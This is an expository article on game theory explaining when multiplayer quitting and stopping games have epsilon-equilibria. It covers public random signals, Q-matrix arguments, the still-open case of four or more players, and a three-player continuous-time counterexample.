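In *Quitting Games and Linear Complementarity Problems* (2017, published in a journal in 2020), Solan and Solan let the players see a public random number at the start of every round. With this signal, every quitting game has an epsilon-equilibrium, however many players there are. Economists call this a "sunspot" equilibrium because the signal has no effect on payoffs and matters only because the players respond to it.

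The signal lets the players choose at random whose turn it is. In the three-player game, for instance, they could use it to draw lots to decide who starts the cycle. Before the draw, each player's expected payoff would then be (1 + 1 + 2)/3 = 4/3.

The proof depends on what everyone gets when one player quits alone. Suppose the players know what they would get if nobody quit now. We look for a lottery that either continues the game or selects a single player to quit. Under this lottery, every player must expect at least what they would get by quitting alone, and any player who might be selected must expect exactly that.

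For example, on Alice's turn in the cycle, continuing is worth (1, 1, 2) to Alice, Bob and Carol, and Alice quitting alone gives them (1, 3, 0). If Alice quits with probability 1/2, their expected payoffs are (1, 2, 1). Everyone expects at least 1, and Alice, the only player who might quit, expects exactly 1.

For some games, such a lottery exists whatever the players would get by continuing. Mathematicians then call the table of payoffs from quitting alone a Q-matrix. Solan and Solan link many lotteries together, so that the result of one is the value of continuing in another. The players use the public signal to carry out the lotteries, and the selected player quits with only a small probability in any one round, so a player who quits out of turn is unlikely to quit at the same time as someone else.

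If the table is not a Q-matrix, some payoffs from continuing have no lottery that works. Solan and Solan add these payoffs to the game as a running reward and make the players slightly impatient. The new game has an equilibrium in which each player stops with a constant probability. As the impatience shrinks to zero, these probabilities cannot all do the same, because their relative sizes would then give a lottery that works for these payoffs. The limit leads to an epsilon-equilibrium of the original game in which the players need no signal.

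Neither argument covers players who lose by quitting alone and do better when anyone else quits alone. If every player is like this, never quitting is an exact equilibrium.

### Drawing lots with information from the game

*Multiplayer Stopping Games with a Conditionally Atomless Filtration* (Simon, Solan and Tomkowicz, November 2026) proves that every three-player stopping game played in rounds has an epsilon-equilibrium for every positive ε, under the same finite-average condition as the two-player result. It proves the same for games with more players if the information that unfolds during play is rich enough to replace the public signal.

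"Rich enough" means that, at every point in the game, the players could use what they have yet to learn to generate a random number between 0 and 1 that is independent of everything they know so far. It is enough for everyone to see a fair coin tossed in each round. To choose one of three players with nearly equal chances, they can wait for ten tosses, which have 1,024 equally likely results, and assign 341 results to Alice, 341 to Bob and 342 to Carol. More tosses bring the chances as close to one third as they like. A coin that lands heads a third of the time also works.

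The condition fails if the coins become predictable too quickly. Suppose the first coin lands heads with probability 1/2, the next with probability 1/4, then 1/8 and so on. The chance that no coin ever lands heads is 29%. After ten tosses, the chance of any further heads is less than one in a thousand, so the remaining tosses are almost useless for drawing lots. An ordinary quitting game reveals no random information, so it fails the condition too.

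Before constructing the strategies, Simon and colleagues replace the payoffs with nearby ones that take finitely many values. They also skip enough early rounds that the players almost certainly know which payoffs will keep recurring. For each player, they find the highest recurring payoff that the player can get by stopping alone, and record what everyone receives when the player does so. The proof then splits into cases based on the resulting table.

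When the table is close to a Q-matrix, the players follow Solan and Solan's strategies but draw lots using information from the game. Everyone continues while the coin tosses accumulate. The player selected by the draw then waits for a round that offers her best payoff from stopping alone, and stops there with a small probability. If she does not stop, the players start collecting tosses for the next draw. A player who stops alone at any other time gets at most her own best payoff from stopping alone, which the equilibrium already gives her, apart from a small error.

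**If the table is not close to any Q-matrix**, the proof follows Shmaya and Solan's method of joining repeating games. With more than two players, the hard part is to show that the chance of ending the game in each stretch does not shrink towards zero. The table's distance from every Q-matrix guarantees this, for much the same reason that the quitting probabilities could not all vanish in Solan and Solan's proof.

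Only the first case uses the rich information. With three players, the proof can use a fixed schedule like the cycle above, so the players do not need to draw lots.

The initial stretch of the game remains to be solved. It has a maximum length, so Simon and colleagues can treat it as a finite game. If nobody stops during this stretch, each player receives the expected payoff from the strategies already constructed for the rest of the game. Generalised backward induction solves the finite game. Combining that solution with the later strategies gives an epsilon-equilibrium of the whole game.

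The result of backward induction depends on the payoffs we assign at the cut-off. If we cut off the three-player quitting game after round 1 and use the cycle's payoffs of (1, 1, 2) as the value of continuing, round 1 has an equilibrium in which Alice quits with probability 1/2, as she does at the start of the cycle. When we used zeros instead, each player quit with probability 0.293. Backward induction can therefore complete a solution of the infinite game only after another method has found equilibrium payoffs for play after the cut-off.

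The theorems guarantee epsilon-equilibria, but these may not be subgame-perfect. In some cases, the other players threaten to punish a player who fails to stop, even though they might not want to carry out the threat.

### The open case

Simon and colleagues do not know whether every stopping game with four or more players has an epsilon-equilibrium when the information is not rich enough. Four-player quitting games are among the unresolved cases. A similar question is open for stochastic games, in which the players' actions can also move play from one situation to another. *Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games* (2026) describes it as unresolved whether equilibria that work for all sufficiently patient players exist when there are three or more players.

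For stopping games, adding a public coin toss to every round would settle the open question, even if the tosses had no effect on payoffs. Most real groups could find something to use as a coin, such as the last digit of a published share price, so the question seems more important for theory than for applications.

### Without separate rounds

The theorems also depend on the game being played in rounds. Laraki, Solan and Vieille (2003), in *Continuous-time Games of Timing*, published in a journal in 2005, let players act at any instant. They proved that two-player games still have epsilon-equilibria if the payoffs are bounded and change continuously over time. But they also found a three-player game that has none when ε is small:

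| Who acts first | Alice gets | Bob gets | Carol gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Bob | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Carol | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Alice and Bob | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Bob and Carol | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Carol and Alice | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| All three, or nobody ever | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This game is easy to solve when it is played in rounds. Each player quits with probability 1/2 in every round. If Alice quits, she is equally likely to get 1 for quitting alone and −1 for quitting with only Carol, and the other outcomes give her 0. If she continues, she is equally likely to get −1 because Bob quits alone and 1 because Bob and Carol quit together, so both choices are worth 0 to her.

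Suppose an equilibrium in continuous time left some chance that nobody acts at time 0. If the game got past time 0, any player could act almost immediately, very probably before the others, and get nearly 1. Each player's expected payoff at that point must therefore be at least 1, which is impossible because the payoffs always add up to 0.

So somebody must be certain to act at time 0. Suppose it is Alice. Then Bob does better by holding back, whatever Carol does. Carol therefore does better by acting, which gets her 0 instead of −1. But if Carol acts and Bob holds back, Alice gets −1 by acting and 0 by holding back, so she would not act. The same argument rules out Bob and Carol as the player certain to act.

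A public signal would not help here because, as Simon and colleagues point out, the proof applies whatever random information the players share. Shortening the rounds does not lead to a solution either. The players can quit with probability 1/2 in every round, however short, but a player who did this at every instant would be certain to quit at time 0.
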